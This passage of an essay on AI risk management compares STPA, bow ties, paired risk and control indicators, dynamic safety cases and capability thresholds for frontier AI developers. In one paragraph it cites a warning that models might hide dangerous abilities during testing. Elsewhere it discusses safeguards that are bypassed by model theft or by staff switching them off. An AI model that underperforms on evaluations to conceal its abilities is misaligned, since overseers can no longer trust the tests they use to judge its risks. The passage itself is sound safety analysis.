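Rismani and colleagues also found missing feedback between the people who collect data and those who later train a model on it. In other scenarios, safeguards did not keep up with retraining, updates or new uses. These are useful entries for a reference, but the researchers did not compare them with an existing safety case or count how many were new. The lead author checked the hazards against published research and with experts, which makes them more credible but does not show what the developers had missed.

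Crombie (2025) reports that an STPA of a language-processing system led to more than 100 proposed mitigations, such as choosing suitable training data and monitoring the model's input. Mylius mentions that Ayvali has applied STPA to the wider process of AI development.

Mylius applied STPA to a published sketch of an AI safety case and identified technical, human and organisational causes of harm that the sketch, which was never meant to be exhaustive, had not made explicit. He recommends STPA for checking the coverage of existing safety cases, but also describes how to build a safety case directly from an STPA. A developer would have to choose one of these uses for any given analysis, because a safety case built from an STPA would need a different reference to check it.

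### Bow ties and paired indicators

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed ten techniques from other industries. They "recommended" bow ties and gave STPA the weaker rating "encouraged". They value bow ties for their simplicity and focus on controls, and STPA for its comprehensive view of the system. Their study is a review, so it does not show what either method would find at an AI company. They do, however, cite an earlier bow tie that maps controls on deploying a harmful AI system.

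In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose indicators in pairs. A key risk indicator measures how dangerous a model could be, for example by its score on certain cyberattack tasks. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work, for example by the share of malicious requests they block. If the risk indicator crosses its threshold, the control indicator has to meet its own threshold to keep the risk within what the developer has agreed to tolerate.

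The following figures are invented to show how this works. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to use a model in an attack, 2% would succeed without safeguards, and the developer will tolerate one success a year. If the safeguards stop a share *c* of the attempts, then

1,000 × 0.02 × (1 − *c*) ≤ 1,

so *c* must be at least 95%. If a more capable model raises the success rate to 10%, the safeguards must stop 99%. Any two of the three quantities (tolerance, capability and strength of safeguards) determine the third.

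The calculation covers only attempts that go through the safeguards. If somebody steals the model and runs it elsewhere, the control indicator could stay at 99% while the safeguards provide no protection. The indicator pairs come from a risk model, which describes how harm happens, and any route to harm missing from it has no pair. Campos and colleagues therefore also call for open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for dangers without a fixed list of categories. Their example is a risk model that assumes dangerous knowledge comes from an AI model's training, which is no longer true once users can supply the AI model with very long documents.

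### Dynamic safety cases

*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan and colleagues, 2024) applies the UL 4600 approach to AI models, so that when an indicator crosses its threshold, developers know which part of the argument to revise. This suits AI because models and their uses change too quickly for people to keep rewriting a safety case from scratch.

The resulting indicators are still derived from the safety case's argument. Suppose a safety case claims that a model cannot carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, and its indicator is the model's score on a set of test tasks. The developer can repeat the test after every update and revise the claim if the score rises too far. But if the argument has no claim about who can switch off the safeguards for a particular customer, the developer won't learn from any test score that staff have been doing so too freely.

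An outside reference could supply that claim. A team could interview the people who operate the model, draw its own diagram of who can change what, and list the safeguards each customer actually has. The developer would then add any missing claims to the dynamic safety case, which would keep them up to date.

### What transfers badly

AI developers have no agreed barrier register. The EU code gives examples of safeguards, such as filtering training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, and limiting who can access a model. A reviewer could use these to start a register, but would still have to add an owner, a performance requirement and a test for each.

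There are also few measured failure rates comparable to those for Norwegian offshore equipment. Stelling and colleagues found no AI developer that published probabilities for its risk scenarios. Tests of AI safeguards are also harder to interpret than tests of offshore equipment. Attackers change their methods once they learn what works, so a measured failure rate may be a poor guide to the rate six months later. Stelling and colleagues also warn that models might hide dangerous abilities during testing.

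Controls can change with each model, so a comparison soon goes out of date. Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between late February and late May 2026. Reviewers should record which model, safeguards and policy they compared, and repeat the affected parts after a major change. Mylius expects that much of an STPA can be reused, because the diagram shows which commands a change affects.

Deciding what to include is also harder. People broadly agree that a plane crash is a loss, but Rismani and colleagues found that the harms from AI are often disputed. Their list for the image generators included loss of creativity and loss of diversity, which some developers might not accept as safety problems. An image generator also has so many possible uses that "use of the platform" is too vague a scope. The researchers narrowed it to producing and publishing a particular piece of work, where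 somebody could control what happened.

Many of the people who could be hurt are neither staff nor customers. Unlike an offshore worker, who knows the equipment, someone harmed by a cyberattack may never have used the model involved. A reference team would have to seek out such people, or experts who know their situation. The EU code suggests consulting communities and interviewing members of the public, though developers can choose other methods.

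AI developers can rely less on operating experience to catch omissions than a shuttle operator can. Stelling and colleagues point out that, for some of the risks AI developers worry about, the first serious event could be irreversible. Finding omissions in advance is therefore more valuable for AI models, even though the available methods work less well.

### The case for capability thresholds

Some of these difficulties support the view that thresholds and tests suit AI better than methods designed for process plants. If a model can't give useful help with a biological weapon, nobody has to list all the ways someone might ask for it. One well-supported claim about the model can cover many scenarios, including ones no analyst has thought of. STPA and bow ties can't do this, because they need an entry for each scenario or threat.

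Thresholds also direct effort to the worst outcomes. A long list of minor hazards could easily distract a small safety team from a few serious ones. Mylius accepts that developers who have already identified hazards of particular concern should concentrate on preventing those instead of trying to cover everything. Koessler and Schuett consider techniques from other industries insufficient without tests for dangerous abilities.

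But a threshold protects only against abilities that somebody decided to test for, and the tests are becoming harder to interpret. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule out confidently that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, and that doing so required more subjective judgements than it would like. Once a model crosses a threshold, the argument has to rely on safeguards. STPA is meant for systems like these, in which software, staff, customers and managers can all misinterpret or undermine one another.

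AI developers could sensibly use capability tests to decide which risks need the most attention, then check the safeguards against those risks with an independent analysis. The analysis need not be prohibitively expensive. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, used STPA to find defects in the company's services. They judged that finding these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Mylius suggests that AI developers start with one or two people and a single threat, and record what the analysis cost and what it found that existing methods had not. To make this a proper cross-check, the developer would only need to withhold the safety case from those people until they had frozen their list.
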